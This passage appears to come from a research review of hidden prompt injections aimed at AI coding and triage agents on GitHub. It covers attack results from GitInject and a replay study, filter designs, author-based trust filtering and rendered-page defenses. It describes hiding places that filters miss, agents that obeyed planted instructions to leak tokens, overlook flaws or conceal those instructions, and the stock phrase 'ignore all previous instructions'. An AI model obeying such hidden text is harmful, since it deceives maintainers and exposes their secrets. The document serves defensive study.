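Telling the agent to keep instructions secret is probably a stronger warning sign than hiding them. In a pull request to Google's agent development kit, the hidden text told the agent to post a comment saying that a bot had verified the change, and not to mention these instructions in any output. Another attack was disguised as an internal task for Claude Code that the user should not see. Maintainers who hide a formatting rule to keep the page tidy have little reason to ask for secrecy. This sign isn't conclusive either, since the README that told models to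 praise a contributor on every commit also told them to keep it confidential.

Nakibly and Babo replayed only the attacks, not the 2,238 harmless items, so the replay doesn't show how well models distinguish the two. Sonnet's 24 warnings could mean that it recognizes attacks, or that it warns about any hidden instruction, including a team's request for reviews in Japanese. Running the harmless items through the same five models would take little effort and show which explanation is right. This would be worth doing before anyone relies on such warnings.

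### Attacks on live pipelines

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) used real GitHub workflows to test what happens when an agent's command runs on a real system, which mock tools can't show. Its software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, posts the attack, checks what changed and deletes the repository. The researchers ran 11 attacks against workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, five times each. The agents started automatically, without a maintainer's approval.

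Some attacks arrived in the text of a pull request or issue, and others in a configuration file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which holds a project's standing instructions for agents. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request. When the workflow fetches the proposed change for review, the agent loads the file and treats it as the project's own instructions, even though nobody has accepted the change.

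| Model | Attacks that worked from pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked from a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
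| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Most of these models are older than those in the replay, but the pattern is similar. Six of the nine resisted every attack in this table that came through pull request or issue text, and the other three were all small, fast models. On both Gemini Flash models, the successful attack persuaded the reviewer to overlook a security flaw, while theft attempts failed. This is consistent with Luna's vulnerability to forged verdicts.

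*GitInject* varied where an instruction arrived, not whether people could see it. Still, whether a model obeys an instruction seems to depend much more on whose authority the text appears to carry than on whether a person can see it. Seven of the nine models obeyed a configuration file that any maintainer could read in the pull request's list of changed files, while four of the five models in the replay ignored HTML comments that were invisible on the page.

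A hidden instruction can also carry the authority of the file that contains it. *When Skills Lie* (2026) examines this combination in HTML comments inside skill files.

An attack's success can depend on the surrounding software as well as the model. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two attacks against Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An attempt to steal a token through pull request text failed in all five runs each on GitHub and GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a pull request's text from the operator's instructions. This is a good reason for caution about the replay, which used approximate prompts.

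Real workflows also exposed errors in simulated tests. Of 14 attacks that worked in live runs, the benchmark AgentDojo predicted that ten would fail, and two other simulators missed all 14. Their mock shells returned nothing where a real machine would have returned a credential. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that GitHub's environment blocked, for example because the agent had no access to the outside network.

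The replay partly avoids the first of these errors because it counted the model's request, whether or not the mock tool returned a secret. The second error can still affect its results. Luna's request to contact an attacker's server showed that it followed the hidden instruction, but a real workflow might have blocked the connection.

In Isbarov and colleagues' tests, an attack that failed in all five runs could still work up to 43% of the time. To check whether the results depended on exact wording, they rewrote two of the attacks ten ways each and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the versions in pull request text failed, and all those in a configuration file worked. They also changed Google's workflow to give pull requests from outsiders access to its secrets, so not every project that uses the workflow would be open to the theft of their Gemini key.

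Several defenses worked whether or not the model obeyed. With no defense, all nine attacks that came through pull requests succeeded. A setting that stops the workflow from leaving its GitHub token in the project's folder blocked three of them without affecting any of five legitimate reviews. Restricting the agent's tools blocked four but also prevented one legitimate review. Neither defense prevented attacks on the reviewer's judgement, since overlooking a flaw requires no tools. Refusing automatic reviews to outsiders blocked all nine attacks, but it also denies those reviews to legitimate outside contributors.

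### What the developers report

AI developers also test their models against prompt injection. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. Attacks on Haiku 5.5 succeeded least often in coding tasks (0.2%) and most often when it operated a computer through the screen (24.4%).

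A second test partly addresses the worry that the census attackers had not adapted. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. On coding tasks, 58% of its attempts worked against Haiku 4.5 and fewer than 0.1% worked against Haiku 5.5. This is strong evidence of progress, though an attacker trained on Haiku 5.5 itself might do better.

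OpenAI's published evidence on coding is older. Its 2025 *GPT-5-Codex system card* describes a test in which outside text was designed to make the model abandon its task or perform a set action later, such as ending with the word "HACKED!". The model ignored 98% of these attacks. But anyone can open issues repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 issues.

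OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer figure for coding agents. According to VentureBeat, its system card for GPT-5.5 instead relies on an internal test of connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google documents its Gemini 3 models in a model card and a separate safety report. No comparable figure appears to exist for Gemini 4 as a coding agent. The companies use different attacks and count success differently, so readers can use the numbers to see whether one company's models are improving, but not to rank the companies.

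### Why the cheap models matter most

A triage agent on a busy project may run hundreds of times a week, mostly on simple tasks, so a small, fast model is the sensible choice. Strangers can also reach this agent more easily than any other. Strong results from a company's best model offer little assurance if the project runs a different model on its issues.

One drawback of using the best model for everything is that strangers can spend the project's money. Isbarov and colleagues filled a pull request with as much text as GitHub allows and asked for a long answer. Claude Opus 4.7 cost the repository's owner $1.11 when it complied and $0.32 when it refused, while the attacker paid nothing.

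Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, obeyed no attack in the replay, pointed out 12 injections and only once failed to answer. For triage, that is arguably a better record than Opus's, even though Opus is much more capable. Luna and Haiku 5.5 are both cheap, current models, and a project can't tell from their size or price which of them will follow a stranger's instructions.

A model's age may matter as much as its size. Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 differ far more than Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 do. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that refer to Google's. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these run an outdated model. A workflow that names a specific model version keeps using it until somebody edits the file or the provider retires the model, and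 maintainers have little reason to check the version while their triage agent still labels issues correctly.

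## Removing hidden text before the agent reads it

In sanitization, a program removes or neutralizes the parts of an issue or comment that could carry hidden instructions and passes the rest to the agent, so that the model never receives the instructions. When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments in their replay, no model followed the attacks, but all of those attacks were in HTML comments.

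### How a filter works

A filter for issues and comments typically takes five steps:

1. It parses the text, working out which parts are paragraphs, code, HTML, images and links.
2. It removes HTML comments, except those inside code.
3. It removes invisible characters, except where a script or an emoji needs them.
4. It deletes or relabels image descriptions and HTML attributes. An attribute is a setting inside a tag, such as a title that appears when the reader hovers over the text.
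5. It passes the remaining text to the agent.

Parsing comes first because GitHub hides HTML comments in paragraphs but displays them in code blocks. A filter that just searches for the opening and closing marks would delete both, and could remove the faulty lines from a bug report about a web page. Deleting text can also join what was on either side of it into something new that needs removing, so a filter should repeat its steps until the text stops changing.

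The developer also has to choose between two kinds of list. A denylist names the constructs to remove, and the filter keeps everything else. An allowlist names the constructs to keep, and the filter drops everything else. Here is the raw text of a short, harmless issue:

```
<!-- Describe the bug below. -->
**Export** fails for `List<int>`.

<details><summary>Log</summary>
Error 12: no such column
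</details>

![Red error box](https://example.com/box.png)

[form]: # "Bug form, version 2"
```

The comment comes from the project's template. The last line is an unused link definition that records the version of the form, and GitHub displays neither. A denylist of HTML comments, invisible characters and image descriptions produces this:

```
**Export** fails for `List<int>`.

<details><summary>Log</summary>
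Error 12: no such column
</details>

![](https://example.com/box.png)

[form]: # "Bug form, version 2"
```

An allowlist of displayed words, bold type, code and image addresses produces this:

```
**Export** fails for `List<int>`.

Log
Error 12: no such column

![](https://example.com/box.png)
```

The denylist doesn't include link definitions, so it leaves in the form's version number and would also leave in a stranger's instruction placed there. The allowlist removes the line even if the filter's developer never thought of link definitions. Both filters remove the words "Red error box", which were the only description of the screenshot for an agent that can't view images.

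An allowlist filter deletes anything missing from its list, including text the agent may need. This is safer than letting hidden text through, as an incomplete denylist does, but it can still do damage. For example, the `<int>` in `List<int>` looks like an HTML tag, so a filter that failed to recognize code would leave only `List`. In March 2026, a developer reported this kind of error in GitHub's own connector for agents, which had removed a type in angle brackets from a code block in the developer's issue. An agent asked to fix a type error would then be working from the wrong code.

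### Four filters in use

GitHub and Anthropic have described four filters applied to text from GitHub before an agent reads it. The filters differ in what they remove and in how much their developers disclose about them.

| Filter | What it removes or changes | Where it acts | Limits the developer states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Hidden characters, and text in HTML comments | Before GitHub passes a user's input to the agent | None specific to the filter |
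| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Turns HTML tags and comment marks into parentheses; redacts untrusted links; normalizes Unicode | Between the event that starts the workflow and the agent | None specific to the filter |
| GitHub's connector | Invisible characters, unsafe tags and attributes, hidden text in code blocks | In the connector, before the text reaches the model | Describes it as covering issues and pull requests |
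| Claude Code Action | HTML comments, invisible characters, image descriptions, hidden attributes, HTML entities | Inside the action, in the project's own workflow | Warns that new ways around it may emerge |

The Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's hosted coding agent, which maintainers can assign to an issue. GitHub says it filters hidden characters from a user's input before passing it to this agent, and gives text in an HTML comment as its example. It doesn't publish a full list of what it filters, so maintainers can't tell whether the agent receives image descriptions or attributes.

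GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents in a project's automated jobs. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists the steps of the system's filter in order. The filter first puts usernames and phrases such as "fixes #123" into code formatting so that they don't accidentally notify anyone or link issues. It then converts HTML tags, replaces links to untrusted sites with "(redacted)", normalizes lookalike characters, cuts off text beyond 0.5 megabytes or 65,000 lines, and removes terminal control codes.

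Judging by GitHub's example, this filter keeps the text of HTML comments and changes the angle brackets around them to parentheses. An agent would therefore still receive a hidden instruction, and the parentheses would make it look more like ordinary prose. GitHub says the conversion prevents injection through tags. It may stop an outsider from imitating the tags that separate the parts of a prompt, but it doesn't stop them from writing instructions in plain English. In the summary of its protections, GitHub credits a different layer, which checks authors, with handling untrusted input.

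AI assistants fetch issues and pull requests through the connector, GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the connector would sanitize the text of issues and pull requests by default. The announcement does not mention HTML comments or image descriptions, though the removal of unsafe tags may cover HTML comments. It also does not mention collapsed sections or text that matches the background, although a feature request for such a filter had asked for protection against both.

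Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude in a project's GitHub workflows, has the longest published list of what it removes. The last item is HTML entities, which are codes that stand for characters, such as `&amp;` for an ampersand. Anthropic also recommends that someone review the raw text of all outside contributions before Claude processes it. This is good advice for projects whose maintainers start the agent by hand, but a triage agent that runs on every new issue starts before anyone can review the text.

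Only that product has the filter. Claude Code Security Review, another Anthropic tool, put a pull request's title into its prompt without sanitizing it when the security researcher Aonan Guan tested the tool. Anthropic replied that it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection.

### Covering every hiding place

Removing hidden text solves the problem only if the filter covers every place where text can hide and every route by which text reaches the agent. Filtering also has a downside if someone needed the text it removed.

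In August 2025, Trail of Bits found that GitHub removed HTML comments from an issue before passing it to Copilot but let through other markup that maintainers could not see on the page. GitHub may now remove that markup too, but its current description of the filter is too short to confirm this.

The published lists also differ. Anthropic removes image descriptions, which GitHub does not mention for any of its filters. GitHub's connector removes hidden text attached to code blocks, which is not on Anthropic's list. If the lists are complete, each company misses a hiding place that the other covers.

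Writing a complete list is possible because Markdown has a limited number of constructs, and a developer can go through the specification and check what GitHub does with each. This is easier than recognizing malicious wording, because an attacker can always try a new sentence. But the list needs maintenance, since GitHub can add a feature to its pages at any time. An outdated allowlist will delete some harmless text, while an outdated denylist may let through text hidden with a new feature.

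Even a filter that strips only comments is worth having now, because it would have removed every attack the census found in issues and pull requests. It will probably be less useful once attackers expect it.

### Covering every route to the agent

An issue's text can reach an agent through a connector, a command-line tool, the event that starts a workflow or an earlier step in the same job. The Azure DevOps attack worked because Microsoft had protected some of its connector's tools but not the one that returned pull request descriptions. Protection can also differ between products. GitHub describes a comment filter for the Copilot cloud agent, but researchers got Copilot Chat and Copilot in codespaces to follow instructions in HTML comments.

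Agentic Workflows needs several mechanisms to cover the routes by which text reaches the agent. Its sanitization steps apply to the text of the event that starts the workflow. When the agent later fetches other issues, a gateway checks that their authors meet a minimum trust level. Some workflows also fetch text with GitHub's command-line tool before the agent starts, so GitHub runs a proxy that applies the same minimum to those requests.

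According to GitHub, this proxy does not apply a project's list of blocked users, because the workflow loads that list after the proxy has started. If a maintainer blocks an account that otherwise meets the trust requirement, a setup step could still fetch that account's text and pass it to the agent.

Hidden text can also reach the agent through files in the repository. GitHub says the connector sanitizes issues and pull requests, so an HTML comment in a README presumably passes through unchanged.

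### A hidden comment that reached Copilot

A report that Guan published on April 15, 2026, conflicts with GitHub's statement that the Copilot cloud agent does not receive HTML comments. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces the report. Guan wrote an issue with a harmless visible request and hid further instructions in an HTML comment. After someone in the maintainer's role assigned the issue to Copilot, the agent followed the hidden instructions and opened a pull request containing four of its own credentials in encoded form.

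The attack got past three protections that GitHub had built around the agent: one that withholds secrets from the agent's commands, one that scans its changes for secrets, and a network firewall. Guan's post explains how each failed but does not mention a filter for comments.

GitHub first closed Guan's report. It called the problem a known issue that "does not present a significant security risk" and said it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant to keep these credentials away from the agent. GitHub then reopened the report, paid a $500 reward and described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation". It explained that commands on the agent's machine could inspect other running programs and said it was looking for ways to restrict this. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable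 to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub confirmed the findings.

None of these replies explains how the comment reached the model. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* mentions a GitHub security roadmap from March 2026, but the plans it describes cover secrets and outgoing connections.

Several explanations are possible, and each has a weakness:

- GitHub may have added the filter after Guan's test. But Trail of Bits had already found in August 2025 that GitHub removed comments, so the filter would have to have lapsed in between.
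- GitHub's wording, "an issue or pull request comment", might cover only replies and not the issue's own description, where Guan put the instructions. But Trail of Bits was also working with an issue's description.
- Copilot may have received a clean copy of the issue and then fetched the raw text with one of its tools. Both accounts could then be true, but Guan describes no such step.
- The filter may have worked when GitHub tried to reproduce the attack and failed when Guan carried it out. GitHub has not said so.

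GitHub does not seem to have explained the conflict publicly. Maintainers who depend on the filter can test it in a private repository. They can hide a harmless request in an issue, such as ending the pull request's description with a particular word, and assign the issue to Copilot. If the word appears, the filter has failed. If it doesn't, the filter may have worked, or the model may have ignored the request. Repeating the request in visible text helps distinguish between the two.

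### What removal costs

A filter that deletes every HTML comment also deletes the legitimate ones. In the census, these made up 98% of the items with hidden text for agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore advise projects not to strip hidden text blindly.

Most projects would lose less from removing hidden text than the 98% figure suggests. The census found hidden text for agents in only 435 repositories, and five of these produced 39% of it. A project that has never used such text loses almost nothing, because most other hidden text is template guidance for people, which a triage agent doesn't need.

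Projects that use hidden text would keep some of its benefits even if a filter removed it before their agent read it. Scripts rather than models read 533 of the 1,519 markers, and a script that gets the raw text directly from GitHub would still find them. Defensive notices are written for contributors' agents, so a filter on the maintainers' own agent does not affect them. A team that wants reviews in Japanese could put the request in its reviewer's configuration file, if there is one, or in visible text.

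The loss is more serious for projects whose agents coordinate through hidden comments. The largest family of markers, with 551 items in 16 repositories, comes from aidevops, which tells its AI workers to skip any passage between two particular markers. If a filter deleted those markers but left visible text between them, the workers would read text they were meant to skip.

Silent removal also has a drawback that the census doesn't measure, which is that the model can't warn the maintainer about text it never receives. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 often gave such warnings in the replay. A better filter would tell the maintainer what it removed and from whose issue. Nakibly and Babo similarly suggest that projects list the markers and template comments they rely on, and treat any other hidden text as an anomaly to review.

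### Filtering by author

Nakibly and Babo propose removing hidden text that outsiders write and keeping what the project's members and bots write. GitHub has built a coarser version, called integrity filtering, into Agentic Workflows. It removes whole issues, pull requests and comments when their authors fall below the trust level the project chooses.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes filtering by content as a cat-and-mouse game, because attackers learn to rephrase an instruction or split it across several fields. Rewording an instruction does not change whether its author is an outsider.

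| Trust level | What qualifies on a public repository |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items from owners, members, collaborators and recognized bots; pull requests from the repository's own branches |
| Unapproved | Items from contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Items from everyone else |

A minimum of "approved", the default for public repositories, hides items at the two lower levels from the agent. Maintainers can also trust or block particular accounts, and add a label to raise or lower a single item's level. A block overrides everything else. The gateway logs each item it withholds, with the author and the reason, so maintainers can check what their agent did not see.

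The connector has a simpler option called lockdown mode, which checks whether an author has permission to change the project's code. If the author doesn't, the connector returns an error instead of their issue or pull request and omits their comments from discussions. The option has no effect on private repositories.

Triage agents are a difficult case for this approach because their job is to read what strangers write. GitHub gives the example of a maintenance workflow that lowers the minimum to "unapproved" to see issues from contributors. But a user with no previous connection to the project, who may be reporting a serious bug, is at the lowest level, "none". The agent can read that report only if the minimum is also "none", and the filter then stops only blocked accounts. Triage agents were also the most common specific target in the census.

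Nakibly and Babo's version avoids this problem because the agent still reads the visible part of a stranger's report and loses only the hidden part. Although they summarize the idea as filtering "by author, not by format", the filter still has to recognize hidden text to remove it from outsiders' issues. This approach does less harm to legitimate users of hidden text, but it doesn't make the hiding places easier to find.

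The census gives a rough idea of what such a filter would keep. The table leaves out 77 items whose authors' roles are no longer known, including one attack. It counts the deleted bait issues as the owner's.

| Whose hidden text the filter keeps | Harmless items kept, out of 2,162 | Attacks kept, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 2,162 | 42 |
| Contributors', members' and project bots' | 2,096 | 13 |
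| Members' and project bots' | 1,466 | 13 |
| Nobody's | 0 | 0 |

"Members" here includes owners and collaborators. Keeping contributors' hidden text as well would save another 630 harmless items and let through no more attacks. These results probably make the looser rule look slightly better than it is. For most of the harmless items outside the markers, Nakibly and Babo used the author's role in November 2026, and someone who was an outsider when they posted may have become a contributor by then. An attacker could also earn the role by getting one small, legitimate change accepted.

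The 13 attacks that get past both rules came from the repository owners' accounts, and 11 of them were the bait issues aimed at other people's agents. GitHub's roles describe an author's relationship to the repository, not to the person using the agent. They help a project protect its own agents, but a developer who sends an agent to work on a stranger's repository needs a different list of trusted people.

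Role labels can also understate an author's standing, because GitHub labels members of an organization as contributors if they keep their membership private. Project leads with this label wrote 299 of the markers. The stricter rule would delete all 299 unless somebody added the leads to a list of trusted accounts.

Template text causes a similar error, because GitHub attributes it to whoever filled in the form. In 50 items in the census, GitHub names an outside contributor as the author of the project's own instructions. A filter could compare the text with the project's templates and keep exact matches. This would be safe as long as the templates are safe, since an outsider who copied one would only repeat instructions the project already gives agents.

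### When a trusted account carries a stranger's text

Filtering by author fails if an attacker takes over a trusted account. GitHub Next acknowledges that comments posted anywhere in the repository from a compromised maintainer's account would still count as approved. A project can block the account once it notices, but until then the agent will read any hidden instructions the attacker posts from it.

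A trusted account can also pass on an outsider's words without anyone breaking into it. GitHub attributes the Discord game bot's issue with the secret million-point award to the account that filed it, not to the user who wrote the request. If the project trusts that account, as it might reasonably do for its own bot, the filter keeps the hidden text. The same thing happens when a trusted maintainer copies a stranger's raw text into a new issue.

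Maintainers can unknowingly raise the trust level of hidden text when they approve something else. Agentic Workflows gives a merged pull request the highest level of trust regardless of who wrote it, and this presumably covers the description. The maintainer who merged it reviewed the code but may never have seen an HTML comment in the description. An approval label can cause the same problem. GitHub also offers an optional feature that treats a maintainer's thumbs-up or heart as endorsing content for agents, though people mostly use these reactions to agree or say thanks.

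Author checks can also fail. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes a fault in lockdown mode that affected copies of the connector shared by several people. The connector checked authors' permissions with the first user's credentials. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, if the first user and a later one could see different private repositories, the connector could wrongly treat an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the model.

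GitHub does not rely on its filters to stop everything. Its *Under the hood* describes a threat model in which the agent will try to read, write and send things it shouldn't. The agent therefore has no access to secrets and can't write to the repository directly, and other software checks its proposed changes before they take effect. These limits would have helped against most of the attempted thefts in the census. They do less against a forged verdict, because choosing a label is part of a triage agent's job.

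### Checking who wrote a marker

A project that keeps its hidden markers also has to guard against outsiders typing the same markers. Nakibly and Babo recommend that an agent or script check who wrote a marker before acting on it, and accept only those from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. GitHub supplies the author's role with each comment, so a script can make this check in a few lines.

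The check should be in the script rather than the prompt, because an outsider can write "posted by the release bot" as easily as copy the marker.

For markers that approve a change or skip a test, Nakibly and Babo prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label. This works only if the project's agents can't also set it. GPT-5.6 Luna applied the labels that attackers wanted in four of the replayed attacks. If one of those labels had meant "approved for agents", an outsider could have used the triage agent to approve their own issue, and every agent that trusts the label would have read it.

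## Letting people and agents see the same text

In November 2025, GitHub published rules for its hosted agents. One is that all context, meaning the information that goes into the agent's prompt, should be visible. GitHub reasons that an agent acts on behalf of the person who starts it, so that person needs to see everything guiding it, including any instructions an outsider has tried to hide.

GitHub gives the example of an issue with instructions written in invisible Unicode. A maintainer who assigned Copilot to it could cause a security incident without knowing the instructions were there. To prevent this, GitHub displays the files it uses to build the agent's context and tries to remove anything hidden with Unicode or HTML tags. It concludes that only information "clearly visible to maintainers" reaches the agent. Trying to remove hidden text can't guarantee that, and Aonan Guan later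 reported that a hidden comment had reached Copilot, so the rule is better read as an aim.

A filter that removes the hidden instructions doesn't necessarily satisfy the rule, because the person and the agent can still have different texts. If the filter also deletes part of a code sample by mistake, for example, the maintainer approves a bug report that the agent never fully receives.

A platform can let people and agents see the same text either by showing the person everything the agent will receive or by giving the agent only what the page displays.

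### Showing people what the agent receives

The simplest way to show people more is to warn them that a text contains something they can't see. GitHub has two such warnings. It announced the first, for the direction controls used in Trojan Source, in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (October 2021). In May 2025, it added a second for hidden Unicode text, which it said could cause code to be interpreted differently, "especially by AI".

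Both announcements cover only file contents, not issues, pull request descriptions or comments, and GitHub does not seem to have announced an extension since. A maintainer who opens an issue full of tag characters may therefore see no warning. The warnings also apply only to particular characters, so an HTML comment in ordinary letters would not trigger them.

Both warnings are notices to people reading a file on github.com, and neither stops an agent. An agent that fetches the file through the API never loads the page that shows them. GitHub suggests opening the file in an editor that displays the characters, and says that anyone who used direction controls intentionally can ignore the notice.

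Warnings can work outside code files. Atlassian highlights direction-control characters in several products, including its issue tracker, Jira, and explains the risk when the reader hovers over them. Highlighting the characters is more helpful than a notice about the whole file, which leaves the reader to search for them.

A raw view shows more than a warning does, but it reveals invisible characters only if the software replaces each one with a readable code such as "[U+E0048]". The issue's raw text is also only part of the prompt, which may include comments, files and project instructions.

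A better preview would be generated from the prompt itself, after any filter has run, so that a maintainer could see what the filter had missed. To keep the preview short enough to read, the software could highlight only the passages that the page doesn't display and collapse exact copies of the project's own template text.

A platform can also keep a record for maintainers to consult after the agent has finished. GitHub keeps session logs for the Copilot cloud agent and links to them from each of the agent's commits, so a maintainer who finds a strange change can trace it to a session. GitHub does not specify in its documentation whether these logs include the full text the agent received. A log of actions alone would show that the agent ran an odd command, but not which sentence in which issue prompted the command. Maintainers need to find that sentence to remove it, and most of the attacks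 in the census were still online months later.

### Building the agent's input from the page

A platform can instead load the page as a maintainer would see it and give the agent only what appears there. Whether this defeats every hiding technique without a list of them depends on how the software reads the page.

The easiest method is to extract the text from the page's HTML. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council web page about bin collections that contained six instructions to AI assistants. The extraction dropped the instructions in the HTML comment and the image description. It kept the visible note and, because it ignored styling, the three instructions that styling had hidden: white text, a block that the browser was told not to display, and an element one pixel wide.

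GitHub removes most such styling from issues, so the undisplayed block would be visible there, but it would still let through white text in a formula. GitHub's API can return an issue as rendered HTML, and a developer could easily assume that text extracted from it matches what maintainers see.

Software can also use a browser to check whether each passage is visible. In their study of the web, Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for it to render, located the injected text and inspected the element that contained it. This catches text in hidden or tiny elements, but someone still has to list the properties to check.

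A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees. The agent reads it with a vision model or optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text. The table compares the two main methods for a GitHub issue.

| Where the text is | Text extracted from the page's HTML | Screenshot of the page |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Dropped | Dropped |
| Collapsed section | Kept | Only the heading, unless the software opens the section |
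| White text in a formula | Kept | Dropped if it exactly matches the background |
| Image description | Dropped by some extractors | Dropped, but the agent sees the image |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Kept | Dropped |
| Ordinary visible text | Kept | Kept |

The agent may miss an error log it needs if the software leaves collapsed sections closed, but software that opens them for the agent also has to open them for the maintainer so that both see the same text.

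White text shows up in GitHub's dark theme but not in its light theme, so a maintainer and an agent using different themes would see different text. Comparing screenshots taken in both themes would expose the hidden text. Software may also be able to read almost-white text on a white background, because it may distinguish shades that people can't. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found that an OCR program could read such text, and blurred low-contrast areas to bring what the program could read closer to what a person can.

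A screenshot leaves out an image's description, but the agent now sees any words in the image itself. The maintainer can see those words too, so they don't count as hidden text, though a small line of writing in a busy picture is easy to miss. A screenshot also leaves out link addresses, including any that the agent needs to follow.

No version of this approach removes an instruction that anyone can read on the page.

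### Evidence from documents

There seems to be no published test of agents that read GitHub issues from the rendered page. Most research on the difference between displayed and extracted text concerns documents, which people read as pages and models usually receive as text extracted from the file.

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, detects hidden instructions by comparing a document's extracted text with what is visible on the page. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to a model. It then renders the part of the page where each passage should appear as an image, runs OCR on it and reports any suspicious words missing from the image. The tool found hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, and raised three false alarms in 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference.

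The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well PhantomLint works. Murray found many of the documents by searching for stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", and PhantomLint looks for passages similar to a list that includes the same phrases. It might miss an attack written as a fake triage note. But on GitHub it should raise fewer false alarms than the census's phrase search did, because people who discuss attacks usually quote them in visible text.

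In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) studied 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from what the page shows. Each of the seven commercial AI services they tested through APIs was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. Liu and Ming consider reading the rendered page the strongest defense, provided the platform does it every time.

None of the 25 techniques worked on Gemini's web chat with documents of one, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. Gemini had apparently switched to extracting text, perhaps to save money, without telling the user. A code platform that switched methods on long discussions would lose its protection on the ones maintainers are least likely to read in full. It would be safer to refuse an oversized discussion, or at least to tell the maintainer that the agent is now working from different text.

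A file can mislead a model without hidden words. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a spreadsheet that stores a budget of 1,000,000 but displays it as $1,000 because its number format divides by a thousand. A manager might approve the smaller figure while a model works from the larger one. Li tested five attacks of this kind, none of which contained an instruction, on four chat assistants and four coding agents. At least one attack misled each of them.

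A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing to remove from that spreadsheet. The nearest equivalent in a GitHub issue is text reordered with direction controls. Li also found 12 places in Office files where at least one extraction program dropped visible content, and 19 where at least one included invisible content.

Cost is the main objection to screenshots. Li estimates that rendering a document and reading it with a vision model costs about 100 times as much as extracting the text. Li's alternative is to work out from the file's markup what an Office program would display, which takes about half a millisecond per document, and to render only the cases that the format's rules don't settle. GitHub has also published rules for its Markdown, so the same method could work for issues. It would closely resemble an allowlist filter and, like one, would need updates.

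Screenshots may have a second benefit, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one as an image. The models followed the text two to 300 times as often as the image. The researchers then converted all untrusted text into images and tried to break the defense with automated attacks and human testers. On banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, the worst-case attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

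Those two models' success rates on software engineering tasks also fell by 9 to 10 percentage points when they received tool results as images, though a third model, Kimi-K2.6, was unaffected. Coding agents have to reproduce text exactly, and misreading one character in an image can break a program.

Zhang and colleagues made pictures of the raw text, not of a rendered page. Their method makes a hidden instruction less persuasive, but on GitHub the agent could still read HTML comments that the maintainer couldn't see. A screenshot of the rendered issue might make hidden instructions less persuasive and also show the agent and the maintainer the same text, but it would need its own test.

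### When a maintainer's approval is a safeguard

Visible context is useful only if somebody looks at it. Platforms often treat a maintainer's decision to start an agent as a safeguard, and that argument depends on four premises:

1. A person looks at the text before the agent acts.
2. The person sees everything the agent will read.
3. The text does not change afterwards.
4. The person would recognize a harmful instruction.

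The first premise is false for most triage agents, which start automatically. It is more plausible for the Copilot cloud agent, which a maintainer has to start. However, GitHub can confirm only that somebody assigned the issue, not that they read it.

The second premise fails whenever hidden text gets past the filter. It can also fail on a clean issue, because an agent gathers more text as it works. It may open other issues, source files and web pages. In RoguePilot, the hidden instruction sent Copilot to a pull request prepared by the attackers. A maintainer can't review in advance what the agent decides to read partway through a task. Limiting the agent to sources the maintainer has approved would solve this, but many tasks require the agent to search more widely.

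An agent can also see different text from the maintainer if the person who posted an issue edits it between the maintainer's approval and the agent's reading. Adnan Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes a gap of this kind, which Khan reported to GitHub in May 2025 and GitHub closed by July. A platform can prevent this by saving a copy of the text when the maintainer approves it and giving the agent that copy. The copy doesn't cover linked web pages, whose owners can still change them before the agent visits.

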